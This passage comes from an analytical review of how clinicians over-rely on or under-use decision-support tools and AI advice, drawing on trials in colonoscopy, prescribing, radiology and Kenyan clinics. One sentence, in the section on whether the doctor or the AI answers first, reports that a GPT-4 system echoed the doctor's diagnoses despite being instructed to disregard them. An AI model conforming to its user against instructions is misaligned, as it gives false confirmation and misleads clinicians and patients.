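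The best-known measurement comes from colonoscopy, where doctors use AI software that highlights possible polyps on the video. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that introduced the software at the end of 2021. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. They measured the share of examinations in which the endoscopist found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

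| Examinations | Number | With an adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before its introduction | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after its introduction | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, after its introduction | 734 | 25.3% |

The unaided rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). There was still a fall after the researchers adjusted for differences such as patients' age and sex.

The fall is unlikely to be due to chance, but loss of skill is only one possible cause. The researchers did not randomly assign endoscopists to work with or without exposure to AI, and they compared different patients at different times. The centres also did 1,382 colonoscopies in the later period, against 795 in the earlier one, so the endoscopists may have been more hurried or tired. The third row of the table supports this, because even with AI they found adenomas less often than before it was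 introduced. Either the software failed to make up for a real loss of skill, or something else about the patients or the work had changed.

Three months is also a short time to lose a skill practised over thousands of examinations. The endoscopists may have kept the skill but searched less attentively on days without the software. A trial that assigned some endoscopists to use AI and others not to, then tested all of them without it, would provide better evidence.

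Automation bias causes errors while a tool is running and its output is wrong, whereas loss of skill causes errors when the tool is absent and could result even from a tool that never makes a mistake. The two may still be connected, as Bainbridge suggested about industrial plants, because a doctor who has become worse at finding polyps is also less able to notice when the software misses one.

Working with a tool can also make users less dependent on it. *An overview of clinical decision support systems* describes tools that teach so well that users may no longer need the tools. Learning carried over from the tool may also have helped the control group in the ACORN trial.

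## What makes over-reliance more likely, and which remedies were tested

Psychologists have offered many explanations for why clinicians skip checks they could have made. Marwa Gadala's 2017 thesis covers at least eight, including social loafing, in which people make less effort because they are working as part of a group. The main explanations concern mental effort, trust and attention, and they suggest different remedies.

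### Effort, trust and attention

Checking a tool's output takes work, and people can avoid that work by trusting a tool that is usually right. Skitka and her colleagues argued that people with automated cues are less likely to look for other evidence or to think hard about the evidence they have. *Black Box Warning*, an article about language models in infectious disease medicine, predicts that doctors will accept the models' output for much the same reason. ISMP suggests that people hand over responsibility to the tool along with the work. If effort is the main cause, designers should make checking quicker.

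Lyell, Coiera and Magrabi looked for signs of reduced effort in the data from their prescribing experiment with 120 medical students. *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (2019) reports the share of time on a scenario that students kept the drug reference open. Among students who opened it, the share was 34% without alerts, 18% with correct alerts and 27% with wrong ones. Students who prescribed the dangerous medicine had spent slightly less of their time on the reference than those who avoided it (25% against 28%).

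The students did check less when they had alerts, but that doesn't explain all their errors. With wrong alerts, 46% prescribed the dangerous medicine despite opening the page that described the danger. So did 35% of students without alerts, which means many people misread or skim a reference even without a misleading alert. Students also left out a safe medicine in 46% of cases where they had opened a page that contradicted the false alert.

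In the 1990s, John Lee and Neville Moray studied operators of a simulated pasteurisation plant and found that they tended to leave control to the automation when they trusted it more than they trusted themselves. A doctor whose trust in a computer stays the same might therefore accept its reading of an unusual heart rhythm but overrule it on a common one, which she is more confident reading herself.

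Over-reliance can result from too little self-confidence as well as too much trust. Suppose a doctor is right 80% of the time but thinks she is right only 60% of the time. If she defers to a tool that she correctly believes is right 70% of the time, her accuracy will fall by ten percentage points. Telling her how accurate the tool is would not help, because her mistake is underestimating her own accuracy.

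In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey argue that complacency and automation bias are both failures of attention. In their account, someone with automation bias may look directly at contrary evidence but pay it too little attention to notice the conflict. This fits the students who opened the right page and still made the error. They also concluded that both problems affect experts as well as novices, and that simple practice or training does not remove them.

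Attention is hard to measure, however. A student who skimmed past a warning would leave the same record in the prescribing system as one who read it but believed the computer. The explanations are also compatible, since people may pay less attention to a tool's output because they trust it or want to save effort.

### The factors in Goddard's review

Goddard's review also asked what makes over-reliance more or less common. The table counts the studies she cited for each factor.

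| Factor | Studies | Studies with clinicians | Do they agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experience | 8 | At least 4 | Partly |
| Trust in the tool | 12 | None that she describes | Mostly: more trust, more reliance |
| Confidence in oneself | 4 | 1 | Yes: more confidence, less reliance |
| Workload | 5 | None that she describes | Mostly: more work, more reliance |
| Time pressure | 1 | None (pilots) | Only one study |
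| Task difficulty | 1 | None (pilots) | Only one study, with the opposite of the expected result |
| The tool's reliability | 5 | None that she describes | Mostly: high reliability, more complacency |

These counts overstate the evidence because some studies appear in several rows. Bailey's 2005 experiment on complacency, for example, appears in five. Only the row for experience includes more than one study with clinicians.

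#### Experience

Physicians with more experience relied less on decision tools and were more likely to recognise wrong advice. The mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues later found the same pattern. But inexperienced users also gained the most from a tool in one of Goddard's studies of computer-aided detection. A hospital that kept a tool from its junior doctors to prevent over-reliance could therefore lose much of the benefit.

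Experience with the tool may have the opposite effect from experience with the task. Bailey found that people monitored a system less well as they became more familiar with it. A senior doctor who has used the same software for ten years has both kinds of experience, so her seniority alone is a poor guide to how carefully she will check. This may explain some of the disagreement between studies, including why Mosier and colleagues found that experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors.

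#### Trust and confidence

Most of the research on trust came from outside medicine. Dzindolet and colleagues (2003) found that people tended to trust an automated aid more than a human one before seeing either perform. Madhavan (2007) found that people relied more on a system presented as an expert than on one presented as a novice. The one study with doctors, Dreiseitl and Binder's experiment on skin lesions, supports the link with self-confidence.

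In Goddard's experiment with 26 general practitioners, how often doctors changed their answers was related to their trust in the particular tool, their confidence in each prescription and the difficulty of the case. Less experienced doctors changed their answers more often. Age, previous use of decision tools and general trust in them made no clear difference. Surveying doctors about their attitudes to computers may therefore be a poor way to predict who will follow bad advice.

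However, her measure included changes from wrong to right, which were more than twice as common as changes from right to wrong. A doctor with good reason to doubt a prescription should often change it. With only 26 participants, the experiment was also too small to rule out modest effects of age or previous use.

#### Workload, difficulty and time pressure

Goddard cited five studies to support the idea that people rely more on a tool when they have more to do. But Prinzel (2005) found that people with a strong general tendency towards complacency reported a higher workload and monitored the system less well, so some of the apparent effect of workload may come from differences between people. In an experiment by Xu and colleagues (2007), pilots performed better on harder trials, perhaps because they inspected the data more closely.

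Lyell and Coiera made mental load more relevant to medicine with their argument about verification complexity. Lyell and colleagues tested this argument in the prescribing experiment by varying the amount of information. Simple scenarios listed three medicines and three other facts about the patient, such as an allergy or a test result, while complex ones listed eight medicines and nine other facts. In a third group of scenarios, the system interrupted students while they read about a drug and made them calculate a dose.

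| Wrong alerts in | Prescribed the dangerous medicine | Left out the safe medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Simple scenarios | 79.2% | 69.2% |
| Simple scenarios with an interruption | 79.3% | 59.5% |
| Complex scenarios | 75.0% | 64.2% |

The error rates stayed level or fell slightly from the first row to the others, and none of the differences was statistically significant. If load caused over-reliance, the rates should have risen. The manipulation did increase load, since students found the complex scenarios more demanding.

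The students also seem to have checked each medicine less thoroughly in complex scenarios, though this did not lead to a detectable increase in errors. They spent 34% of their time in the drug reference in simple scenarios (median length 2 minutes 45 seconds) and 20% in complex ones (median length 5 minutes 25 seconds). That is about a minute in either case, or roughly 18 seconds per medicine in a simple scenario and 8 seconds in a complex one. These figures are approximate because the percentages exclude scenarios in which students never opened the reference.

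A further analysis in 2018 measured mental load directly. According to the summary in *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*, students who missed the dangerous medicine had experienced significantly less load than those who caught it. This is the opposite of what the cognitive-load explanation predicts. The most likely reason is that checking takes effort, so students who skipped it had an easier time. If so, their low load resulted from relying on the computer, and the finding supports the idea that people rely on tools to save effort.

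Five extra medicines are a small burden compared with a night shift, so the experiment does not show that exhausted doctors check as well as rested ones. But there is little experimental evidence that a lighter workload alone would prevent over-reliance on prescribing alerts.

Goddard's only evidence on time pressure came from a study of pilots. In the later pathology experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, a ten-second countdown did not make negative consultations more frequent, though it may have made their effects worse.

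#### Reliability

Several studies, mostly from aviation, found that people were more complacent when a system was highly but not perfectly reliable. Less reliable systems sometimes led to better monitoring, but according to Madhavan, a tool stops being useful below about 70% reliability. Two other studies found that people watched a system more closely when its reliability varied than when it stayed constant.

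Users of a less accurate tool can follow wrong advice more often even if they are more watchful, because they receive much more of it. Their watchfulness alone is therefore not a reason for hospitals to prefer such a tool. Suppose that one tool is wrong in 5% of cases and its trusting users follow 60% of the wrong advice. They will follow wrong advice in three of every 100 cases. If another tool is wrong in 30% of cases and its watchful users follow only 20% of the wrong advice, they will do so in six of every 100.

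The factors also affect one another. In a 1997 paper on the use and misuse of automation, Parasuraman and Riley listed trust, mental workload and risk among the influences on whether people use it. They warned that interactions between the factors, and large differences between individuals, made automation use hard to predict. An experiment that changes one factor at a time can't show, for example, whether inexperienced doctors suffer more from time pressure than experienced ones.

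### Remedies from the older research

Researchers had tried few remedies on health care staff by the time of Goddard's review.

| Remedy | Studies | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching people about automation bias | 2 | Students, pilots | One found fewer commission errors, one no effect |
| Exposure to failures during training | 1 | Volunteers in a process-control simulation | More checking |
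| Accountability | 3 | People in flight simulations | Two found less bias, one no effect |
| Explaining why the tool may be wrong | 1 | Volunteers outside medicine | Disputed |
| Less prominent display | 2 | Clinicians in one study | An effect in the clinical study only |
| Updated confidence levels | 1 | Pilots | More appropriate reliance |
| Information in place of commands | 1 | Pilots | Less harm from wrong advice |
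| Critiquing the user's own answer | 1 | Laboratory staff | Better performance, even with inadequate advice |

#### Training and exposure to failures

Explaining automation bias to Skitka's students reduced only their commission errors. A 2001 study of aircrews by Mosier and colleagues found no benefit from training. Goddard thought training reduced complacency more clearly than it reduced automation bias, and cited three studies in support.

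Letting people experience a tool's failures may work better than telling them about the risk. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) tested this with 24 people who used a decision aid to diagnose faults in a simulated industrial process. Those who had seen the aid fail during training checked its later advice more thoroughly than the others, but still did not check everything they should have. The experiment was too small to establish how many commission errors the training would prevent.

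The medical students in the prescribing experiment had received the simplest form of training, a warning and an instruction to double-check, but eleven of the 120 did not open the reference in any of the six uninterrupted scenarios. However, the instructional video showed only a correct alert, so the students did not see the system fail before they started.

#### Accountability

*Check the box! How to deal with automation bias*, a paper on software for selecting job applicants, cites a flight simulation in which people showed less automation bias when they were responsible for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. This suggests that the effect of accountability depends on what people are accountable for. Making a doctor accountable for the number of patients she sees could easily increase the bias.

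A 1997 study by Mosier and colleagues found no benefit from making pilots accountable to somebody else. Pilots who already felt accountable made fewer errors, but they may have been more conscientious. It is also unclear how much accountability a hospital could add, because doctors already answer for their patients' care, whereas students in a flight simulator start with almost nothing at stake.

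#### Changing how the advice appears

The main clinical evidence on display prominence comes from Berner and colleagues, whose experiment with a diagnostic program suggested that doctors were more likely to follow a wrong diagnosis when it was prominent on the screen. Making suggestions less noticeable could therefore reduce over-reliance, but doctors would probably also miss more correct ones. A study of complacency by Singh (1997) found no difference when researchers moved a monitoring task from the side of the screen to the centre.

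Other display changes are meant to help people rely on a tool only when they should. McGuirl and Sarter (2006) had two groups of 15 instructor pilots fly simulated approaches in which ice could build up on the aircraft. One group knew only the decision aid's overall reliability. The other also saw the aid's level of confidence in its current assessment, and these pilots had fewer stalls and were more willing to reverse an action that was not working.

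A doctor who knows only that a tool is right 90% of the time cannot tell which tenth of its advice to doubt. A general warning cannot solve this problem. Showing a confidence level for each case could, but only if the levels are accurate. If the tool assigns high confidence to its wrong advice, it would direct her attention to the wrong cases.

Sarter and Schroeder (2001) also studied pilots in icing conditions, and compared a display that described the ice with one that told the pilot what to do. Nine pilots used each display and another nine had neither. Both displays helped when they were accurate, but when they were inaccurate, the pilots using them did worse than those with neither, and the loss was greater with the display that gave commands. A pilot who is told only where the ice is still has to choose a response, which gives her another chance to notice that something is wrong.

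In medicine, the equivalent would be a tool that reports "irregular beats, no clear wave before each one" instead of "atrial fibrillation". The result for pilots may not carry over, since a doctor with a few seconds for each tracing might find the description less useful than the label.

Goddard also counted explanations of a tool's reasoning as a remedy, citing Dzindolet and colleagues. They found, however, that explaining why an aid might err risked increasing over-reliance. People who had seen an aid make mistakes tended to distrust it, but those who learned why it might err trusted it and relied on it more, even when this was unwarranted.

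#### Critiquing the user's answer

Stephanie Guerlain and colleagues tested a program for laboratory staff who identify antibodies in patients' blood before a transfusion. The staff worked through the problem themselves, and the program pointed out likely mistakes as they went. They did better with the program even when its advice was inappropriate for the case.

A critique may be safer than a ready-made answer because it appears after the user has examined the evidence. But the comparison group worked without critiques, so the experiment does not show that critiquing is better than ordinary advice. It is also a single study of a task with well-established rules. A program can detect a skipped step in an antibody test more easily than a flaw in a doctor's reasoning about chest pain.

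### Explanations from a language model

Language models can explain their advice in ordinary prose, so researchers are again studying whether explanations help people catch errors. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 published cases, each with a short description and at least one CT or MRI scan. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or with GPT-4 output in one of three formats: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

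| Format | Model's diagnosis correct | Gain over unaided radiologists (95% interval) | Radiologists who followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis alone | 75% | 5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) | 25–31% |
| List of five | 65% (first on the list) | 2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) | 30% |

The ranges in the last column reflect whether the model's explanation was correct. Spitzer and colleagues concluded that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct the model's errors. The last column supports this only in comparison with the list, because radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with step-by-step reasoning as with hardly any explanation.

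Radiologists' better results with step-by-step reasoning than with the bare diagnosis could be entirely due to cases in which the model was right. The model was right more often in this format, and radiologists followed its correct diagnoses 91–94% of the time, compared with 81–90% for the bare diagnosis. Multiplying these rates by the model's accuracy gives 73 to 75 correct answers per 100 cases with step-by-step reasoning and 61 to 68 with the bare diagnosis, a gap large enough to account for the seven-point difference between the two groups. The explanation may have reduced under-reliance without affecting over-reliance.

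The poor result for the list is more striking because in three of the seven cases where the first diagnosis was wrong, the correct one was further down, yet most radiologists chose the first. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete and discourages doctors from considering other diagnoses. This could explain why the radiologists missed diagnoses that were not on the list, but not why they preferred the first item to a correct one below it. The first item's position may have mattered, as prominence did in Berner's experiment.

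The model also made its mistakes on different cases in different formats. It gave only four wrong diagnoses with step-by-step reasoning and five with the bare diagnosis, so one unusually misleading scan could change the percentages considerably. The percentages also include radiologists who would have made the same mistake without the model.

The researchers tried to remove the first problem by analyzing only the cases where all three formats were equally right or wrong, apparently eight of the 20. Accuracy was then 94% with step-by-step reasoning, 96% with the list and 90% with the bare diagnosis, compared with 78% for unaided radiologists. Step-by-step reasoning no longer had an advantage. But radiologists could hardly have scored so highly unless the model was right in nearly all of these cases, so the comparison barely tests whether they resist wrong advice.

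### Whether the doctor or the AI answers first

Another possible remedy is to make doctors commit to an answer before they see the advice, much as the makers of computer-aided detection for mammograms intended. In 2026, Everett, Bunning and colleagues compared answering first with seeing the advice first in a trial of 70 American doctors, nearly all of them in internal medicine (*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*).

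The doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases with a specially instructed version of GPT-4. One group saw the system's analysis before giving their own. The other group answered first, pasted their answer into the system and then decided whether to revise it. For both groups, the system could produce a summary that compared the two analyses and criticised each diagnosis.

Doctors scored 85% when the AI system went first and 82% when they went first. Before seeing any AI advice, the second group scored 75%. The 3.0-point difference between the two orders was not statistically significant (95% interval −1.7 to 7.6). On the final diagnosis and the next steps, the decisions most likely to affect a patient, doctors scored 8.9 points higher when the AI system went first (1.1 to 16).

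The system scored 87% alone, so doctors who moved closer to its answers would usually improve. If it had been wrong more often, the same influence could have lowered their scores. Everett and colleagues did not plant wrong advice or report results separately for cases in which the system erred, so their trial cannot show whether seeing the advice first is safer.

The trial provides some evidence of harm. Among doctors who answered before seeing the advice, scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they saw it and fell in 12 (8%). Eleven of the 12 falls were by one point on a four-point scale. Some falls may reflect second thoughts or inconsistent marking rather than the advice, but it is unclear how many, because no group revised its answers without advice.

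Everett and colleagues also found that when the doctor answers first, that answer can influence the system's, a problem the older research had no reason to consider. They compared the doctor's and the system's answers in 29 cases from each group. The system's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it had already seen them, but in only 3% when it had not. The system sometimes followed the doctor even though it was instructed to disregard the doctor's answer.

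If the system receives the doctor's answer before it completes its analysis, a doctor who has made a mistake may get what looks like independent confirmation of it. Designers could avoid this by having the system finish its analysis first and show it only after the doctor has committed to an answer. Everett and colleagues did not test that arrangement.

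## Whether findings about older tools carry over to AI advice

Clinicians made extra errors when electrocardiogram software, prescribing alerts and other older tools gave wrong advice. AI systems also give wrong advice, so clinicians could over-rely on them too if they treat AI advice much as they treated advice from the older tools. The most direct test is to repeat the old experiments with AI systems.

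Researchers who tested AI advice mostly found the same kinds of error as with older tools, among pathologists, breast screening readers and physicians using ChatGPT. As in the earlier studies, most of the participants were doctors who made the final decision.

Clinicians therefore very likely over-rely on AI at least sometimes. How often is harder to predict, because the effect varied widely even among the older tools. False prescribing alerts caused nearly five times as many extra errors as the wrong outputs in Goddard's four studies did.

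### How language models differ from the older tools

The older tools were narrow, and many of their mistakes were easy to see. Radiologists could dismiss most false marks on a mammogram at a glance, and an alert system could warn only about dangers that someone had written a rule for. A language model takes questions on any subject, including follow-up questions, and answers in fluent prose.

Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, used a rule-based system before introducing AI Consult, which uses a language model. According to *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), the rule-based system and other efforts to improve care together had a large effect, but the system struggled with the variety of situations clinicians faced. A tool that uses a language model can advise on patients whom no rule covers, which removes one cause of omission errors, but it can also give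 wrong advice about many more kinds of patient.

This breadth lets doctors seek advice on diseases they know little about. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of such advice on 28 doctors at a Chinese hospital, half of them blood specialists. Each doctor diagnosed five patients from their admission records, first alone, then with a language model's list of ten possible diagnoses, and finally with the model's reasoning as well. The specialists did not improve significantly, but the non-specialists improved until their scores no longer differed measurably from the specialists'.

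When the right diagnosis was missing from the list, the doctors' answers were much more likely to stay the same or get worse, and showing them the reasoning did not help. Yu and colleagues took this as a sign that wrong lists mislead doctors. It is weak evidence of over-reliance, because they counted unchanged and worse answers together. A doctor who was wrong at first and ignored the list would probably have stayed wrong, and so would have been counted too. The estimate is also extremely imprecise. The odds of an unchanged or worse answer were 46 times as high when the right diagnosis was missing, with a 95% interval from 6 to nearly 5,900.

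The table sets out how each difference might affect over-reliance.

| Feature of language models | Expected effect on over-reliance | Evidence from clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| They are wrong less often | More, because checking seldom pays | Goddard described none; her evidence came from outside medicine |
| They cover almost any question | More, because clinicians can ask about unfamiliar fields | Non-specialists gained most in the study by Yu and colleagues, which did not isolate the harm from wrong lists |
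| They write fluently | More, because wrong advice reads as well as right advice | *Augmentation or erosion?* identified no direct test |
| They explain their advice | Less, if the explanation exposes the mistake | No clear reduction in the experiments by Yu and colleagues or Spitzer and colleagues |
| They answer follow-up questions | Less if clinicians ask for contrary evidence, more if the model defends its mistake | The trials by Qazi and Everett did not isolate this |
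| They may answer differently when asked again | Less, if clinicians notice the conflict | Yu and colleagues measured the variation but not its effect on doctors |

The last difference is that a language model can give different answers about the same patient. Yu and colleagues submitted 158 patient records to seven language models, five times each, and the lists of diagnoses changed from one run to the next, most of all with GPT-4o. As a quick check, a doctor could ask twice and look more closely if the answers conflict, but this would miss any mistake that the model repeats.

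### Fewer errors, but harder to catch

Greater accuracy can reduce the total harm from a tool while making each remaining error harder to catch. People check less when a tool is nearly always right, and the remaining errors may be more plausible if improvements remove the obvious ones first.

In this invented example, doctors use an older and a newer tool on 1,000 cases each. They are equally careful with both, missing 10% of obvious errors and 70% of plausible ones.

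| Invented figures, per 1,000 cases | Older tool | Newer tool |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious errors by the tool | 80 | 2 |
| Plausible errors by the tool | 20 | 18 |
| Obvious errors that doctors miss | 8 | 0.2 |
| Plausible errors that doctors miss | 14 | 12.6 |
| All errors that doctors miss | 22 | 12.8 |
| Share of the tool's errors that doctors miss | 22% | 64% |

The newer tool leads doctors to make about nine fewer errors, but they miss almost three times as large a share of its mistakes. An experiment that reported only this share would make the newer tool look far more dangerous. If doctors stopped checking the newer tool, they would miss all 20 of its mistakes, slightly fewer than the 22 they missed with the older one. If it made 30 mistakes and nobody checked, it would do more harm than the older tool.

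The remaining errors may be hard for doctors too. Toma and Yusupov (2026), in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, argue that AI systems perform reliably only on common presentations, so automating routine work would leave clinicians with the hardest cases while their skills decline. This is an argument, not a finding, but the rare blood disease study offers some support for part of it. Language models did better on patients whose admitting doctors had come closer to the right diagnosis (correlations of 0.57 and 0.65 on two measures of accuracy). If doctors and models tend to fail on the same patients, doctors will catch fewer of a model's mistakes than its overall accuracy would suggest.

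### Whether clinicians learn from outcomes

Clinicians might learn to distrust an AI system after seeing what happens to their patients. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this in two online experiments with 223 doctors. Each doctor saw 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. An AI system had supposedly labelled 30 as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. The doctor decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered.

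The labels were meaningless. In the first experiment, with 105 doctors, 70% of patients in each group recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, with 118 doctors, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so it had no effect. At the end, the doctors rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

| | "Highly sensitive" patients | "Low sensitivity" patients | Correct rating |
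|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: share given the drug | 89% | 56% | |
| Experiment 1: rated effectiveness | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 for both |
| Experiment 2: share given the drug | 78% | 37% | |
| Experiment 2: rated effectiveness | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 for both |

The doctors followed the labels and mostly still believed them after 60 patients. In the first experiment, they rated the AI system's reliability at 3.65 out of 5. Neither this rating nor their general attitude to AI predicted how they treated patients. On average, each doctor mistakenly withheld the drug from about 13 "low sensitivity" patients. In a real clinic, six or seven more of those patients would have recovered if they had received it.

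A wrong label can also distort the evidence that might show it is wrong. In the first experiment, the average doctor treated about 27 patients in one group and 17 in the other. With so few patients, a doctor could easily see one group do 15 points better by luck. But lucky differences would go in each direction equally often, so they cannot explain the average 18-point difference in the doctors' ratings.

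In the second experiment, the doctors had better evidence that the drug was useless, because about 18 of the roughly 25 patients they left untreated recovered. Perhaps they judged the drug by the recovery rate among treated patients, which was 70% and close to their ratings for "highly sensitive" patients. That would be a mistake about how to judge a drug rather than excessive trust in AI, but it would not explain why their ratings for the other group were lower.

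The experiments did not include a group without labels or a group with labels from a human expert. In an earlier study by the same team, members of the public made the same mistake even though nobody had told them the labels came from AI, so the effect may have little to do with AI itself. Vinas and colleagues accept that trusting the labels may have been reasonable, since the doctors knew nothing about the disease and probably assumed somebody had validated the system.

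Doctors in practice know far more about their patients' diseases, which should help them recognise bad advice. But they often learn the outcome weeks later or not at all, and they rarely see 60 similar patients in a row. So they are unlikely to learn from outcomes alone when to distrust a tool, especially one that is rarely wrong.

### Whether clinicians under-use good advice

The opposite worry is that doctors ignore AI advice that would help them. The usual evidence is a trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, which compared physicians who had access to GPT-4 with physicians who had only conventional resources. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that physicians with GPT-4 scored 76% and the others 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.60). GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

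The physicians gained only two of the 18 points that separated unaided doctors from the model. They may have rejected good advice, consulted the model too little, or asked it about only part of a case. The averages do not distinguish between these explanations or rule out over-reliance.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes this trial as the only randomised one of open-ended diagnostic reasoning, but several later trials also tested it and found larger benefits. Doctors in the trial by Everett and colleagues scored almost as well as the AI system, perhaps because the procedure showed every doctor the system's analysis. In Qazi's trial, by contrast, many physicians never consulted ChatGPT.

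Novices can gain even more. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* (2026), researchers randomly assigned 68 students to work with or without a language model. Students with the model put the correct diagnosis first in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for the others. On a case of granulomatosis with polyangiitis, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, 85.3% of students with the model were right and none of those without it were. Students with the model clearly did not under-use its advice, but they would have had little chance of noticing if it had named the wrong disease.

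Goh's result is therefore weak evidence that doctors generally neglect AI advice. The study used a model that is now old, and later trials suggest that doctors' response to the advice depends largely on how they receive it and how much they already know.

### Advice during a live consultation

Most of these experiments used written cases, which contain all the relevant facts and involve no real patient. *Do as AI say*, a 2021 experiment on AI advice to physicians, acknowledged that a web-based test captures little of the risk in a real decision and that physicians might behave differently in practice.

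Simulated consultations are a step closer to practice. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, 13 Spanish family doctors each spoke with 20 patients played by a language model. The cases were deliberately difficult. In randomly selected consultations, software listened to the conversation and displayed possible diagnoses and questions to ask.

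Doctors could give up to three diagnoses. After statistical adjustment, they included the right one in 74.6% of consultations with the software and 62.3% without it, a gain of 12.3 percentage points (95% interval 2.7 to 22.6). Consultations took about 11% longer with the software. The comparison favoured the software because doctors without it could not use any reference material. One of the researchers worked for the company that makes it.

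When the software's main suggestion was wrong, doctors' first diagnoses matched it more often if they could see it, which suggests over-reliance. The adjusted difference was 17 points, with an interval from about −3 to 37. This is compatible with no effect and also with one as large as the 33-point increase in Tsai's electrocardiogram experiment.

When the software's main suggestion was wrong, doctors gave the right diagnosis first in 12% of consultations if they saw the suggestion (6 of 51) and 30% if they did not (14 of 47). If the suggestion was right in all the other consultations, a rough calculation from the published totals shows that doctors were right in 82% of those with it (73 of 89) and 64% without it (47 of 73). Right suggestions would then have helped about as much as wrong ones hurt, by 18 percentage points each, so the software would have to be right about half the time for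 the benefit to offset the harm. It was right in 62% of these difficult consultations. The researchers did not plan this comparison, so it only justifies testing the question in a larger trial.

They also reported that the software improved results most on the hardest cases (by 44 points) and worsened them on the easiest (by 8 points). The second result may not reflect over-reliance, because they had classified the cases by how well doctors without the software did in the same experiment. Some cases would have counted as easy only because those doctors were lucky, and another group would tend to do worse on them with or without the software.

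During live assistance, the software had only the information the doctor got from the patient, which creates a problem that written cases cannot reproduce. If the doctor forgot to ask about a recent journey, both could miss malaria, and their agreement would seem more reassuring than it should. A wrong suggestion early in the conversation could also lead the doctor to ask the wrong questions. The software's prompts might prevent this by reminding the doctor what to ask, but the trial did not test them separately.

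### Language models in Kenyan clinics

Penda's clinics provide some of the best evidence from routine care. They mostly employ clinical officers, who diagnose and prescribe independently after completing a three-year diploma. In the first version of AI Consult, the clinician pressed a button to get advice from GPT-4o. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 consultations from July to September 2024 in which clinicians had requested full feedback.

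The reviewers judged that 115 of the responses (8%) contained harmful recommendations. Clinicians appeared to have adopted 25 of these fully and 42 partly, or 58% in all. Yet in 62% of all consultations, clinicians changed nothing in response to the advice. The reviewers found safety concerns in 547 of the clinicians' initial notes, but credited the tool with fully or partly removing a risk in only 118 consultations. Over-reliance and under-reliance therefore seem to have occurred in the same clinics.

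The two shares cannot be fairly compared to judge how readily clinicians accepted bad and good advice. Some clinicians may have intended to give an unsuitable drug before the tool recommended it, and the study had no group working without the tool to show how often this happened. Others may have acted on good advice without updating the record. Follow-up reviews found no patients harmed by the recommendations.

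Penda then redesigned the tool to run automatically and show a green, yellow or red signal. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) tested this version in a randomised trial in 16 clinics, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without it and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned hospital care or suffering harm from a missed diagnosis.

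Treatment failed in 2.2% of patients with AI support and 2.0% without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimated odds of failure were lower with AI support (odds ratio 0.77, 95% interval 0.55 to 1.08). The plausible effects ranged from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. These results make a large increase in treatment failures unlikely, but the trial was too small to rule out rare serious harm.

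Reviewers also rated the clinicians' notes and found more appropriate diagnoses and treatment plans with AI support. But clinicians could copy the tool's suggestions into the record, so better notes do not necessarily mean patients received better care.

The reviewers then examined 1,000 red alerts, which the tool showed when it classified the clinician's plan as having a serious problem. They rated 918 of these alerts safe and appropriate, 40 neutral, and 42 unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The reviewers judged 716 of these decisions unjustified. Even if clinicians had wrongly followed all 42 unsafe alerts, more than 600 of the unjustified decisions would have involved safe and appropriate advice. Under-reliance was evidently the more common problem with red alerts, although some clinicians may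 have had good reasons they did not record.

Researchers cannot tell from red alerts how often clinicians made omission errors, which would occur when the tool displayed green although something was wrong and the clinician therefore did not check. To measure these errors, researchers would have to review consultations with green signals and compare them with similar consultations in which the clinician saw no signal.

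## How the findings are cited, and their place in rules and liability for medical AI

Goddard's two best-known figures are the 26% increase in wrong decisions when a tool's advice is wrong and the 6–11% of cases in which clinicians replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Writers on patient safety and medical technology often repeat these numbers, or similar ones from single studies, in a sentence or two. Most leave out the conditions under which the numbers were measured, and some misstate what they mean.

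### How the figures changed in retelling

In its article on the patient who received diltiazem instead of Dilantin, ISMP wrote that clinicians overrode their own correct decisions in favour of wrong advice 6% to 11% of the time, and that the risk of an incorrect decision rose by 26% when the technology was wrong. It credited the first figure to Goddard's 2012 review and the second to her 2014 article. Patient Safety Solutions later repeated both attributions.

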